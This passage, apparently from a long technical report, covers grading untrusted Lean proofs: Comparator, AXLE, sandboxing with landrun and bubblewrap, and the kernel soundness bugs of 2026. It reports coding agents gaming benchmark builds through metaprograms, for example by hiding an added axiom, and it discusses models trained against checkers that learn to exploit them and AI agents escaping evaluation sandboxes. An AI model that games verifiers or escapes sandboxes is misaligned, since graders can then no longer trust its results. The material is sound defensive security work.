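Chris Bailey doubted that one tool could serve everyone. Replaying everything makes sense for a high-profile result but is too slow for a training loop, and Bailey expected AI developers to put their own requirements ahead of a common standard. Carneiro said that SafeVerify's documentation described its behaviour reasonably well, but that it would be hard to write a formal specification from which someone could prove that a pass means the theorem has a proof.

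In October, Henrik Böving described the tool that became Comparator, in a discussion Rute opened. Böving was developing it at the Lean FRO, the organisation behind Lean. The design assumes that the challenge file is trustworthy and that the solution file may be "arbitrarily evil".

### Why reading a compiled file is risky

Under that assumption, even opening the solution's `.olean` file is dangerous. To load such files quickly, Lean maps them straight into memory and follows the pointers inside them (memory addresses of other data) without checking that the pointers are valid. A malicious submission could therefore produce a damaged file that corrupts any program that reads it. If that program is the checker, the attacker might be able to make it print "accepted" without checking anything.

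Comparator avoids this by exporting the proof. A separate program, lean4export, reads the `.olean` files and writes the declarations and proof terms as lines of text, with no code to run. The lines refer to one another by number rather than by memory address, so a bad reference only causes a failed lookup.

The exporter still has to read the dangerous file, so Comparator runs it in a separate, sandboxed process. Böving explained that even if an attacker took over this process, they could only use it to send text to the verifier. The verifier would check that text like any other proof, and a false proof would still have to get past the kernel.

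Exporting proofs also protects against some kernel bugs. Lean's release notes describe soundness bugs that an attacker could exploit only by running a malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel. An attacker can still exploit other bugs through an exported proof, and these can make Comparator accept an invalid proof too, unless the grader also uses other kernels.

The main drawback is that, according to de Moura, the current approach doesn't scale to the largest Lean projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines. The Lean developers are working on a binary export format and on ways to re-check only part of a project. A binary format would need careful validation when it is read, or it could bring back the problem that text export solved.

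### Running Comparator

A grader sets up Comparator with a short configuration file. For the theorem `four`, which states that 2 + 2 = 4, it could look like this:

```
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["four"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"]
}
```

The first two entries name the grader's file and the submitter's file. The third lists the theorems to judge, so the solution can contain any number of other lemmas. The last lists the permitted axioms. Another setting adds a second kernel.

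The *Comparator* documentation describes what happens next:

1. Comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox, then exports it in another.
2. It does the same with the solution.
3. It checks that each listed theorem has the same statement in both exports, including every definition the statement depends on.
4. It checks the axioms behind each listed theorem.
5. It sends the solution's exported declarations through the kernel.

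If all these steps succeed, the solution proves the listed statements using only permitted axioms.

The last step runs inside Comparator's own process. According to the documentation, this is safe because the worst remaining attack is a proof that makes the kernel accept something false, and moving the kernel to another process wouldn't prevent that. Sandboxing the challenge is probably unnecessary, since the grader wrote it, but it adds almost no overhead.

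Before the run, the grader also has to make sure that everything the challenge imports and the project's build configuration are trustworthy. Lean's build tool, Lake, accepts configuration files written in Lean itself, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lake* explains. A submitter who controlled such a file could run code before any of the checks began.

Graders should also avoid compiling the solution on the same machine before running Comparator, even to see whether it works. Metaprograms in the solution could rewrite the challenge so that it states an easier theorem, and Comparator would then correctly report that the solution matches the altered challenge. Graders who want a quick test build first should do it on a different machine or in a disposable copy of the project.

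Comparator began as a separate program, which users had to install along with the exporter and the sandbox. Lean now includes it as the command `lake comparator`. For solutions that may be malicious, the Lean Language Reference advises always adding the `--paranoid` option, which checks the proof with several independently written kernels.

The new command can also start from existing exports. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with 175,187 modules (Lean's term for source files). Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, provided exports of the proof and of a challenge with its five main theorems, along with this command:

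```
lake comparator --config comparator.json \
  --challenge-from-export challenge.ndjson --solution-from-export solution.ndjson
```

Anyone who runs this check can skip the build, so none of the submission's metaprograms run on their machine. They need about 100 GB of memory, because the solution's export is a 62 GB text file. They also need to know that the challenge export states the right theorems. Sutherland's copy of the challenge export was identical to one that a separate project had published.

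This proof also shows how slow the strictest check can be. The build finished at 16:43 UTC on 20 November, and `leanchecker` had replayed every module by about 18:17. When Sutherland updated the results at 22:05, `lake comparator` had confirmed the statements and axioms, but its kernel checks were still running. The official kernel processes an export on a single thread, so the machine's other processors couldn't speed it up. Several other kernels had already accepted the whole proof.

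### The argument over a fast mode

Most submissions are much smaller. In October 2025, Böving timed an early version of Comparator on a recent proof of an Erdős problem. The check took 20 seconds on one processor core, including the time to recheck proofs from Mathlib, whereas Kevin Buzzard had feared it would take an hour.

However, Böving and Rute thought 20 seconds was probably too slow for reinforcement learning. Jannis Limperg had explained earlier in the discussion that the expensive processors training the model sit idle while the checker works through each batch of proofs. Limperg wanted an option to trust a supplied copy of Mathlib and keep it loaded between submissions.

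Böving could see how to add a fast mode but didn't want one in the official tool, because "Comparator accepted it" would then have more than one meaning. Anyone who needed a faster check could instead export each theorem from a trusted library as an axiom and add it to the permitted list. The checker would still process the library's definitions, but it could skip the proofs. Niels Voss asked that any fast version have a different name, so that a flaw in it wouldn't damage trust in the full one.

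Rute agreed that the slow tool's result should be final but thought a fast tool was also necessary. Otherwise, Rute warned, "we will train our models to exploit weaknesses in Lean's front end", and nobody would notice. For example, if a proof passed every tactic but failed in the kernel, a model might respond by switching off the kernel check.

Checking the shared copy of Mathlib thoroughly once, then replaying only the new material in each submission, seems a good compromise because thousands of submissions use that same copy. The grader still has to keep submissions from changing it.

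### AXLE: leaving out replay

AXLE doesn't replay submissions. Xin and colleagues left replay out because it is slow and because they consider the attack it prevents rare in proofs written by AI. AXLE's `verify_proof` tool does reject declarations marked `unsafe`, which can use functions that bypass the kernel.

AXLE also saves time by keeping Mathlib loaded, but it runs each request in its own sandboxed process so that one submission can't affect the next. In a test that only compiled 5,000 competition proofs on an eight-core machine, AXLE handled 2.09 requests per second, compared with 1.03 when starting Lean afresh for each proof. Kimina Lean Server, which reuses long-running Lean processes without this isolation, handled 2.13, so isolating each request reduced throughput very little. Isolation doesn't replace replay, however, because a submission can still add a fake theorem to its own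 environment.

Xin and colleagues ran their comparison with SafeVerify and Comparator on a 16-core machine, four requests at a time. These are the fuller figures for the 1,000 requests:

| Checker | Median time per request | Requests per second | Time for all 1,000 | Requests with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `verify_proof` | 0.97 s | 0.43 | About 38 minutes | 100% |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 s | 0.107 | About 2.6 hours | 99.9% |
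| Comparator | 95.7 s | 0.026 | About 10.5 hours | 93.8% |

The times for the whole set follow from the request rates. The paper's totals are four times as long, apparently because they sum the times of requests that ran in parallel.

Comparator is about 99 times slower than `verify_proof` by median time but only about 16 times slower by throughput. A few heavy proofs take up much of the total time for both tools, and the ten-minute limit cut off Comparator's slowest cases. Throughput is the better guide to the computing bill for a training run, while median time better reflects the wait for feedback on a typical proof.

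Replay accounts for only part of the gap, because SafeVerify and Comparator also reload the imports for every request. A checker that kept Mathlib in memory and replayed only the submission's own declarations might be much closer to AXLE's speed, but none of the three works this way.

### Is the missing check safe to leave out?

The evidence that the attack is rare comes from the same 1,000 requests. `verify_proof` and Comparator agreed whenever Comparator finished. SafeVerify disagreed with `verify_proof` seven times, each time rejecting a file the other two accepted. These were false rejections rather than attacks, caused by private helper lemmas in the files. Lean includes the module's name in a private lemma's internal name, so the same lemma had different names in the target and the submission, and SafeVerify reported it as missing.

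At most one false pass could be among the 62 requests that Comparator left unfinished. SafeVerify reached a verdict on all but one of the 1,000 requests, and `verify_proof` had accepted 58 of those 999, so `verify_proof` accepted at most 59 in total. Comparator confirmed 58 passes, which leaves at most one among the unfinished requests.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) offers some further support. Breitner, who works on Lean's checkers, had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

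But agents have come close to the attack that AXLE leaves out. Xin and colleagues themselves describe submissions to FormalQualBench, a benchmark from the company Math Inc, in which the coding agents Codex and OpenCode got files to pass a plain build by manipulating the elaborator. One submission used a metaprogram to add an axiom, and built the word "axiom" from two fragments so that it never appeared in the source. `verify_proof` rejects this file because its audit finds the axiom. If the metaprogram had added an unchecked theorem instead, `verify_proof` would have found no axiom and accepted the file.

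False passes that were rare in the past may also not stay rare once a model trains against the checker, because training rewards the model for exploiting any flaw it finds. AXLE's operators might not notice, because a false pass looks like a real one until a stricter tool examines it. The published comparison covers only a tiny fraction of AXLE's requests.

A grader can combine tools. Rute suggested using fast checks first and slower ones as resources allowed, and treating any disagreement as a sign of a bug or an exploit. In AXLE's sample, only about 60 of the 1,000 requests (6%) passed `verify_proof`, so Comparator would have had to run only on those. The proportion would rise as a model improved, but during training the grader could still send a random sample of passes to Comparator to look for false passes. For published scores, it makes sense to check every pass.

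AXLE itself has offered Comparator as a slower alternative. However, according to a release-candidate version of AXLE's *Comparator* page, this option supports only Lean 4.21.0 and ignores the version the user requests, so it could reject a valid proof written for a newer release.

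## Sandboxing submissions that can run code

Replay and export protect the verdict from what a submission does inside Lean. They don't protect the machine while the submission compiles.

A Lean file can run code as soon as Lean processes it. The command `#eval` compiles an expression and runs it, an `initialize` block can run when another file imports the file containing it, and every custom tactic is a program. This code can read and write files, use the network and start other programs. Grading a proof therefore means running untrusted code with the permissions of the grader's account. The Lean Language Reference warns that building a malicious library without protection can compromise the whole system, "after which no further meaningful checks are possible".

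*Can Lean REPL/LeanInteract be sandboxed?* (Voss, 2025) describes a project that uses a language model to turn requests in ordinary language into Lean, then runs the result. A user could ask the model for harmful code without knowing Lean. Sebastian Ullrich suggested copying Mathlib's automated builds, which use a sandboxing tool called landrun. Luis Scoccola was using Docker containers.

### What a grader has to protect

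| What | What a malicious submission could do |
|---|---|
| The Lean toolchain | Replace the compiler or the kernel, so that later checks accept anything |
| Library caches | Alter the compiled copy of Mathlib that later submissions use |
| The challenge file | Swap the statement for an easier one |
| Other submissions | Copy an unpublished proof, or damage it |
| The result record | Write "accepted" without proving anything |
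| Credentials | Use the grader's access tokens to publish results or reach other systems |

Damage to the first two outlasts the submission that caused it. In the discussion Rute opened about Comparator, Chris Henson suggested that someone who had already compiled a solution could just delete the project's `.lake` directory, where Lean's build tool keeps its output, or make a fresh clone. A fresh clone restores the challenge file, but neither step would repair the toolchain, because it normally sits outside the project.

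### Comparator's sandbox: landrun and Landlock

The standalone version of Comparator relies on landrun, which in turn uses Landlock, a security feature of Linux. (The Linux kernel enforces Landlock's rules. It has nothing to do with Lean's kernel.) Landlock lets a process give up permissions, as Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, explains:

1. The process lists the kinds of access it wants to restrict, such as writing files or connecting to TCP ports.
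2. It adds exceptions, such as "may write in this directory".
3. It applies the rules to itself. Linux then refuses every listed kind of access that has no exception.

The process can't remove these rules, and every program it starts inherits them. Landrun applies them to any program from the command line, without administrator rights or a container.

*Comparator* lets the sandboxed build read the entire file system but write only to `/dev` (where Linux exposes devices) and the project's `.lake` directory. The export step can write only to `/dev`.

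That directory also holds the compiled challenge and usually the libraries. Comparator builds and exports the challenge before it runs any of the solution's code, so later changes to the compiled challenge have no effect. A grader that reused the directory for the next submission would lose this protection.

The maintainers of lean-eval, the benchmark behind Lean's public leaderboard, tested a more elaborate attack in May 2026. After its build finished, a submission would leave a program running that would replace the compiled solution just before the export. The sandbox blocked the shell and the other utilities they tried to start, and they concluded that the attack was impossible. Even a successful swap would probably gain the attacker little, because Comparator would check the replacement file like any other.

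### What landrun leaves open

Since a submission can read the whole file system, it can read any password or token that the grader's account can read. Landrun can restrict TCP connections on Linux 6.7 or later, but it only plans to support UDP, another common way to send data over a network (Zouuup, *Landrun*). A submission might therefore be able to read a secret and send it out. The simplest precaution is to keep secrets off the machine.

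UNIX sockets are another gap. Programs on the same machine use them to communicate, so a sandboxed program could send requests to an unrestricted one and have it act on its behalf. Comparator's documentation tells users to start the tool through `systemd-run` with these sockets blocked, and says that Linux 7.1 will fix the problem. Newer versions of Landlock can restrict UNIX sockets and UDP, but only if the program that sets up the sandbox enables these restrictions.

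Landlock itself can't currently stop a process from changing file permissions or looking up a file's size and dates, although ordinary Linux permissions still apply. It also doesn't restrict the use of files that were already open when the sandbox started.

The worst failure is running a submission with no sandbox at all. In best-effort mode, landrun applies fewer restrictions on older versions of Linux and none on those without Landlock. The build then works normally, with no sign that anything is wrong. To catch this, lean-eval runs a test before each evaluation, in which a dummy submission tries to write to five places: the temporary directory, the home directory, the directory above the project, a location reached through a link inside `.lake`, and `.lake` itself. The evaluation goes ahead only if the write to `.lake` itself succeeds and the other four fail.

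A second test checks for leaked credentials. Automated systems often pass access tokens to programs as environment variables, so lean-eval plants fake tokens and checks that the submission can read only five harmless variables, such as the list of directories to search for programs. Because the test permits only those five, it also catches kinds of token that nobody thought to ban.

Rute found Landrun "quite onerous" to install because it needs Linux and the Go programming language, which nothing else in the Lean ecosystem requires.

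### Bubblewrap, containers and virtual machines

The newer commands built into Lean, `lake comparator` and `lake check`, sandbox submissions with bubblewrap instead of landrun. According to the Lean Language Reference, the system's files are read-only, home directories are invisible, and the submission can write only to `.lake`. The network is available while Lean fetches the project's dependencies, but not during the build, the export or when external checkers run. These restrictions close the main gaps in the landrun version, though a secret stored outside the home directories may still be readable.

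Bubblewrap and containers both rely on namespaces, a Linux feature that gives a group of processes a separate view of files, networks and other processes. Salaün, who wrote Landlock's documentation, argues that namespaces were not designed for access control and that their complexity can create security problems. His warning about namespaces is fair, but bubblewrap's policy for this job is stricter than landrun's.

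A virtual machine goes further by running a second operating system on simulated hardware. The start-up times below are rough and depend on the setup.

| Method | What separates the submission from the grader | Cost | Typical start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| landrun | Rules enforced by the grader's own Linux system | Almost none | Milliseconds |
| bubblewrap | A separate view of files and network, on the same Linux system | Almost none | Milliseconds |
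| Container, such as Docker | Much the same, plus a packaged set of software and optional memory limits | Disk space, and upkeep of the package | Around a second |
| Virtual machine | A separate operating system | Reserved memory and some lost speed | Seconds to a minute, or under a second for specialised lightweight ones |

The first three share one Linux kernel with the grader, so a serious kernel bug could let a submission escape. A submission in a virtual machine would have to break the software that simulates the hardware, which exposes much less to attack than the kernel does.

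Start-up time matters more when the checker is fast. An extra 20 seconds is tolerable for a leaderboard using Comparator, whose median run takes 96 seconds, but adding it to AXLE's one-second check would make a training run about twenty times slower. A training pipeline can avoid most of this delay by using one virtual machine for many submissions and putting a light sandbox around each, but then a submission that escapes its sandbox exposes the others in that machine.

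### A grading arrangement

An arrangement for untrusted submissions could work like this:

1. **Record the submission.** LeanEval's *Submit* asks for the exact version of the source code and stores an encrypted copy before the evaluation.
2. **Start a fresh environment** from a clean image, under an account without administrator rights.
3. **Install the toolchain and libraries** from trusted copies and make them read-only. No submitted code has run yet.
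4. **Add only the proof files** to a clean copy of the grader's project. LeanEval copies `Submission.lean` and the files in the `Submission` folder, and ignores everything else, including any altered challenge or build configuration.
5. **Test the sandbox**, as lean-eval does with its five writes.
6. **Build and export inside the sandbox**, with no network, no credentials, and limits on time, memory and disk space.
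7. **Copy out only the exported text.**
8. **Compute the verdict outside**, record it, and delete the environment.

Step 3 could mean compiling all of Mathlib for each submission, because the Lean manual requires `lake comparator` to start with no `.lake` directory. The standalone Comparator's documentation, however, allows a downloaded Mathlib cache if the grader trusts it. This seems reasonable as long as no submission has ever been able to write to that cache.

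A scoring pipeline can easily run submitted code before the sandbox starts. In April 2026, a change to lean-eval's preparation script made it build files the submitter controlled. The maintainers reverted the change in May, which restored the barrier between preparing the project and building it. The script may now only fetch dependencies and download compiled libraries. Lean-eval also tests that `lake env`, a command that just sets environment variables for another program, doesn't run any of the submission.

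A submission can also print any text to the build log, so a grader that searched the log for "accepted" could be fooled by a submission that printed the word. Anyone who keeps the log for debugging has to treat it as untrusted text.

Comparator computes its verdict outside the sandbox but on the same machine. Using a second machine is safer, because a submission that breaks out of the sandbox still can't reach the checker. Harbor (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, added a similar option in May. The agent works in one sandbox, and a separate sandbox receives only the files named in advance and verifies them. The verifier can't inspect anything else the agent left behind, but this hardly matters for a proof, because the export contains everything the kernel needs.

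### How limits change the score

Neither Landlock nor landrun limits processor time or memory, so the grader has to set these limits separately, for example through the container or virtual machine. Without them, a single endless loop could block the queue. LeanEval also allows each submitter at most four active submissions.

Lean has its own limit, which counts small memory allocations instead of seconds, so it doesn't depend on the machine's speed. But a submission can raise this limit or turn it off in its own source code, so it can't replace an outside limit.

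A correct proof that hits a limit normally counts as a failure. How much this lowers a score depends on how often the prover's submissions are correct. In the comparison by Xin and colleagues, Comparator timed out on 6.2% of requests, but these timeouts hid at most one success because so few of the submissions were correct. If 90% of a stronger prover's submissions were correct, and correct and incorrect ones both timed out at that 6.2% rate, the measured score would be about 84%.

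A tight time limit probably penalises provers that rely on long proofs or heavy computation most heavily, because those proofs are the most likely to time out.

Small differences in resource limits or hardware can also change scores. An example in the documentation of AXLE's hosted *Comparator* sets a limit of 120 seconds and 4,096 megabytes. Xin and colleagues measured a median of 96 seconds, so a 120-second limit would leave little room for slower proofs. The same proof can also pass on an idle machine and fail on a busy one. Two scores are comparable only if the graders used similar limits and hardware, so a leaderboard should publish its limits and hardware.

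Reporting "timed out" separately from "rejected" also helps. AXLE has done this since July 2026, with separate errors for running out of time and running out of memory. Lean's own commands, `lake comparator` and `lake check`, return 0 for a pass, 1 for a rejection and 2 if the check couldn't run, but `lake check` also returns 1 when the build fails. A proof that ran out of memory during compilation would probably look like a bad proof, unless the grader read the optional report that gives the outcome of each step.

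For published results, a grader can rerun the submissions that timed out once with much higher limits. This takes little compute if there are few of them, and it shows how many points were lost because of the original limit.

### The sandbox joins the trusted base

Trusting a verdict from this arrangement also means trusting the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware. In December 2025, Rute thought that almost no Lean users, and none of the AI systems of the time, could carry out an attack in which a solution rewrites the challenge file. In 2026, AI agents broke out of restricted evaluation environments, so graders can no longer assume that a submission's author lacks the skill. A proof file lets an AI system run code on the grader's machine, and a system that can submit repeatedly can learn from each failed attempt. Graders can limit what it learns by returning only the verdict and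 a short error message.

A grader can avoid running submitted code by asking for an export instead of source files. Comparator's checks all use the exported data, so it doesn't matter if the submitter tampered with the build. But a pass doesn't show that the export came from any particular source code. Accepting exports also gives the submitter direct control over the data the kernel reads, so a bug in the kernel would be enough to get a false proof accepted.

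## Soundness bugs in proof kernels

A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. If the kernel has one, a grader can correctly compare the statements, audit the axioms, replay the proof and sandbox the build, and still record a false pass.

### Why one false theorem is enough

People usually demonstrate a soundness bug with a proof of `False`, the statement that has no proof. Anything else follows from it:

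```
theorem anything (h : False) : 2 + 2 = 5 := h.elim
```

The theorem that `False` implies 2 + 2 = 5 is valid in Lean. A Lean proof can use an assumption by handling every way it could have come about, and `False` cannot come about in any way, so there are no cases to prove. Normally the theorem is useless because nobody can supply `h`, the proof of `False` that it requires. A soundness bug can let someone supply `h`, and one more line then proves 2 + 2 = 5, the Riemann hypothesis or its negation. A prover that found a single such bug could use it on every problem in a benchmark.

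A soundness bug may be in the logic or in the program that implements it. Bertrand Russell found an error in Gottlob Frege's logic in 1901. Its rules allowed a set of all sets that don't contain themselves, which leads to a contradiction. Any program that implemented those rules correctly would accept a proof of `False`. If only the program is wrong, patching it is enough.

Some people worried about Lean's logic in 2026, particularly its nested inductive types, which were behind the Collatz case below. Breitner thought the worry was overblown. The theory always seemed plausible to him, but he would expect mistakes in the code, which involves "some hairy bookkeeping".

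### A search that found nothing in Lean

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 search several kernels for soundness bugs. It produced seven proofs of `False` in Rocq, two in nanoda (the external Lean checker, written in Rust) and none in Lean's official kernel.

Despite that zero, the Lean kernel already contained the Collatz bug when Claude searched it, and Claude missed it. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, lists every Lean version before 4.32.2 as affected. The counts also can't be used to rank the kernels, since several proofs of `False` can come from one mistake and a model may be better at searching one codebase than another.

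### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" with no `sorry` in it, produced with AI assistance. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a post by two formal-methods specialists, he used the soundness bug behind it "cheekily" in the launch of his company. The company uses Candle, a proof checker with its own correctness proof, which Kumar co-wrote.

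The bug was in the kernel's treatment of inductive types, which are types defined by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a tree can be a node with a list of smaller trees:

```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

`Tree` is a nested inductive type because it appears inside another inductive type, `List`. The kernel handles it in three steps:

1. It makes an auxiliary type, a copy of `List` specialised to trees.
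2. It processes `Tree` and the copy together, as two ordinary types that refer to each other.
3. It translates the results back, so that they mention `List` again.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes a bug in how the kernel handled types with a phantom parameter, one that none of the type's fields mention. When the kernel copied such a type, it dropped the expression the submitter had supplied for that parameter without first type-checking it. An ill-typed expression there could lead the kernel to accept a proof of `False`.

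Ordinary source code can't trigger the bug, because the elaborator does check the arguments. Kumar's proof relied on a metaprogram that sent the declaration directly to the kernel.

The security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) gives a slightly different cause, which includes a deliberate collision between hashes, the short fingerprints that the kernel uses to recognise expressions it has seen before. Lutra Security treats the collision as a way around the kernel's cache and "not [the bug's] cause". Lutra Security's account fits better with the repair, which adds the type check.

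Brossard also built a demonstration that proves 0 = 1. Lean accepted it at its strictest trust setting, `#print axioms` listed nothing, and `leanchecker` accepted the replay. The tools fared as follows:

| Tool | Affected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Yes | It never checked the phantom argument |
| `#print axioms` | Reported no axioms | The false proof used none |
| `leanchecker` | Yes | It replays proofs through the official kernel |
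| Comparator with only the official kernel | Yes | The bad declaration survives export |
| lean4lean | Yes | Its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's |
| nanoda, a week out of date | Accepted Kumar's proof | It had a different bug |
| nanoda, up to date | No | It checks the argument, and the other bug is gone |

The old version of nanoda checked the expression that the official kernel skipped, but still missed the error in Kumar's proof. The expression was a projection, which takes one field out of a structure, such as the first coordinate of a pair. A projection also carries the name of the structure it applies to, and nanoda didn't verify that name. Kumar's proof put a projection with the wrong structure name where the official kernel didn't check, so neither checker caught it.

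Jeremy Chen reported the nanoda bug, which was fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that both discoveries came when they did because models had become good enough to find such bugs.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of `False` and reported it as issue 14576. The Lean developers pushed a fix an hour later. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) dates the patched release to the same day and urges anyone checking possibly malicious proofs to upgrade nanoda as well. Brossard's advisory, sent on 2 August, still said no stable version had the fix, although de Moura had announced the new releases on 1 August.

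An hour is very fast, but it is counted from when somebody reported the bug. Kumar had picked a famous conjecture and published the result, so people were bound to look closely. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* adds that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could find the cheating. The same trick in a routine benchmark lemma could have gone unnoticed for much longer in a pipeline where nobody reads the proofs.

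### Which July bugs could mislead Comparator

Six days before the Collatz fix, the Lean developers released a patch for another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026). Comparator was not vulnerable to the bug, which only a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit. Such a metaprogram already had "other, blunter, ways" to get a bad proof accepted.

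More repairs followed. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI helped the Lean developers search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity, and six of the resulting fixes went into Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve kernel changes in all, including the patches for Hulin's bug and the Collatz bug. The table sorts them by their effect on a grader that uses Comparator without an external kernel:

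| What the kernel now does | Soundness bug? | Could it mislead Comparator? |
|---|---|---|
| Type-checks arguments to phantom parameters (14577, the Collatz fix) | Yes | Yes |
| Recognises universe expressions that may turn out to mean `Prop` (14613) | Yes | Yes |
| Rejects stray local variables in `opaque` definitions (14498, Hulin's bug) | Yes | No |
| Closes a gap in the module system (14609) | Yes | No |
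| Rejects names containing `_nested`, which clash with its own auxiliary types (14616) | Yes | No |
| Checks for stray local variables in more places (14607) | Possibly | No |
| Requires uniform universe parameters in recursive definitions (14608) | Not known to be one | No known way |
| Simplifies more universe expressions in inductive types (14615) | No | No |
| Checks further internal conditions (14621, 14631, 14632, 14633) | Listed only as hardening | No known way |

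Comparator avoided most of these because it works from exported text. A stray local variable, for instance, is left over from a check and has no meaning outside it, and the export format presumably can't represent one. The Collatz declaration was ordinary data with a type error, so the export preserved it.

De Moura notes that all of the bugs from the OpenAI search, like the Collatz bug, are reachable only through metaprogramming. This restriction doesn't fully protect graders, because a metaprogram can run inside the sandbox and leave behind a bad declaration for Comparator to export. Issue 14613, for example, came from that search and could still mislead Comparator. A grader that had also run nanoda would have been protected, because nanoda caught every bug from the search.

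### The August bug hunt

De Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August, about the wider search for soundness bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes the repairs released three days earlier. They address two mistakes in the kernel's logic checks, a memory fault and an outdated arithmetic library.

One mistake was in the test for whether something is a proof of a statement. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so the kernel must not let anyone extract data from them. If it did, and one proof contained the number 0 while another proof of the same statement contained 1, the extracted numbers would have to be equal, which gives 0 = 1.

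The kernel has a guard against this, but applies it only to terms it identifies as proofs. To identify them, it computed each term's type and simplified it. If the simplification got stuck, the kernel should have raised an error, but it classified the term as not a proof and skipped the guard. OpenAI's internal models generated an exploit for this bug. A bogus proof based on it also passed a second kernel, nanoda, so even a grader running both could have accepted a false theorem.

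The other mistake was in a cache. The kernel constantly checks whether two expressions are equal by definition, and this check can return "no" for a pair that is equal but hard to compare. The cache grouped expressions that the kernel had found equal, so if the kernel had found that A equals B and that B equals C, it would return "yes" for A and C, even where a direct comparison returned "no".

Each "yes" was correct, but the same question could get different answers at different times. For every inductive type, Lean generates a recursor, a function that expresses proof by induction on that type. The recursor has a type and computation rules, and a carefully ordered series of questions could make them disagree, allowing a proof of `False`. Selsam reported the bug, again using OpenAI's models, and an OpenAI agent turned it into two distinct exploits. Nanoda rejects both. The fix replaced the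 groups with a plain record of the pairs already compared, and the kernel now also checks that each recursor's rules fit its type.

The memory fault was in the runtime, which keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object and frees the object when the count reaches zero. Enough references made the count overflow, and the runtime could then free memory that the kernel was still using. An attacker could have built on this to prove `False` on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Limiting the checking process to less memory than that would probably have stopped the attack.

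The arithmetic library was GMP, which de Moura had defended in 2022 as heavily tested and easy to replace. Lean's portable Linux releases came with version 6.1.2, and versions before 6.3.0 have bugs that can give wrong results in corner cases. The fix was to ship a newer version, so de Moura was right that the library was easy to replace. The kernel also now rejects numbers larger than 128 megabytes, which keeps the arithmetic within the range people normally use.

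### Weak code or better bug-finders?

Between 22 July and 21 August, the Lean developers released fixes for at least eight soundness bugs, including the memory fault. Breitner writes that very few had been found in the many years before. The kernel may have been weaker than people believed, or the people and machines looking for bugs may have got better.

The change in timing suggests that the bug-finders changed, since AI helped find or exploit at least seven of the eight bugs. In the same period, bugs also turned up in Lean outside the kernel. Trail of Bits came across the string-slicing fault while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code review method. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an overflow in Lean's runtime, found by fuzzing a verified compression library (feeding it masses of generated input until something breaks).

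The Collatz bug affected every earlier version of Lean 4, so years of use and at least one AI search did not expose it. Some of the mistakes were quite ordinary. For example, the code for inductive types had its own copy of the faulty test for proofs, next to a comment that it should use the shared version, so the developers had to repair that copy separately.

The kernel was weaker than its track record suggested, and AI made the weakness visible. The record came mostly from honest users, whose tactics almost never send the kernel the strange declarations that trigger these bugs. It was therefore good evidence of how the kernel handles honest proofs, but it provided little evidence about proofs written to deceive.

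In Machine Logic, Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, blames soundness bugs on the design of systems like Lean and Rocq, which he argues put too much into the kernel. Set theory and the simpler logic behind HOL Light start from a few principles, and users derive inductive types and recursive functions from them. The derivations are tedious, but they are done outside the kernel, so a mistake in them can't produce a contradiction. Paulson says that several soundness bugs in Rocq came from pattern matching with recursive functions inside the kernel, and that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs, though few.

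Inductive types recur in the list of repairs, which supports Paulson. His approach may even be possible in Lean. In August Breitner announced `lean-inductive-models`, a tool that rebuilds any Lean inductive type from five basic ones and proves that the usual computation rules hold. It caught both exploits of the cache bug.

It isn't clear whether discoveries of soundness bugs will slow down. In December, Breitner called the summer's finds a "short spike". De Moura said of the Collatz bug, in a comment Brossard quotes, "This is going to keep happening." Max and Thomas, who wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, both expect more soundness bugs and have a $256 bet. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated proof of a significant result that passes Comparator but contains a flaw that takes experts at least 48 hours to find. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or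 a misleading statement. Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms for a living, is betting that experts would find it sooner.

### Would restricting metaprogramming help?

Since exploiting the Collatz bug required a metaprogram, some people proposed removing or restricting metaprogramming so that nobody could express the attack. The idea has some appeal because the elaborator would have rejected Kumar's declaration.

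De Moura called the suggestion misguided. Lean's elaborator is untrusted by design, so soundness can't depend on it refusing to build a bad term. An attacker could also bypass it by writing the compiled `.olean` file directly or altering the program's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject an ill-typed declaration wherever it comes from.

This seems right, and is clearest for a grader that accepts exports. A submitter could type the bad declaration into the export file by hand, so banning metaprograms would not prevent this. A ban would also take away custom tactics, which honest users and AI provers rely on.

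Thomas takes the other side of the bet mainly because metaprogramming also helps defenders. He points out that if someone rewrites the Collatz declaration as ordinary source code, the elaborator immediately reports an error. A metaprogram could do this for every declaration in a suspicious proof and list the ones that fail. It could work from the exported file in a fresh Lean process to avoid running the submitter's code. Some legitimate declarations would probably fail as well, because tactics can produce terms that can't be printed and read back correctly, so a failure would be a reason to investigate the proof, not to reject it.

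## Independent and formally verified kernels

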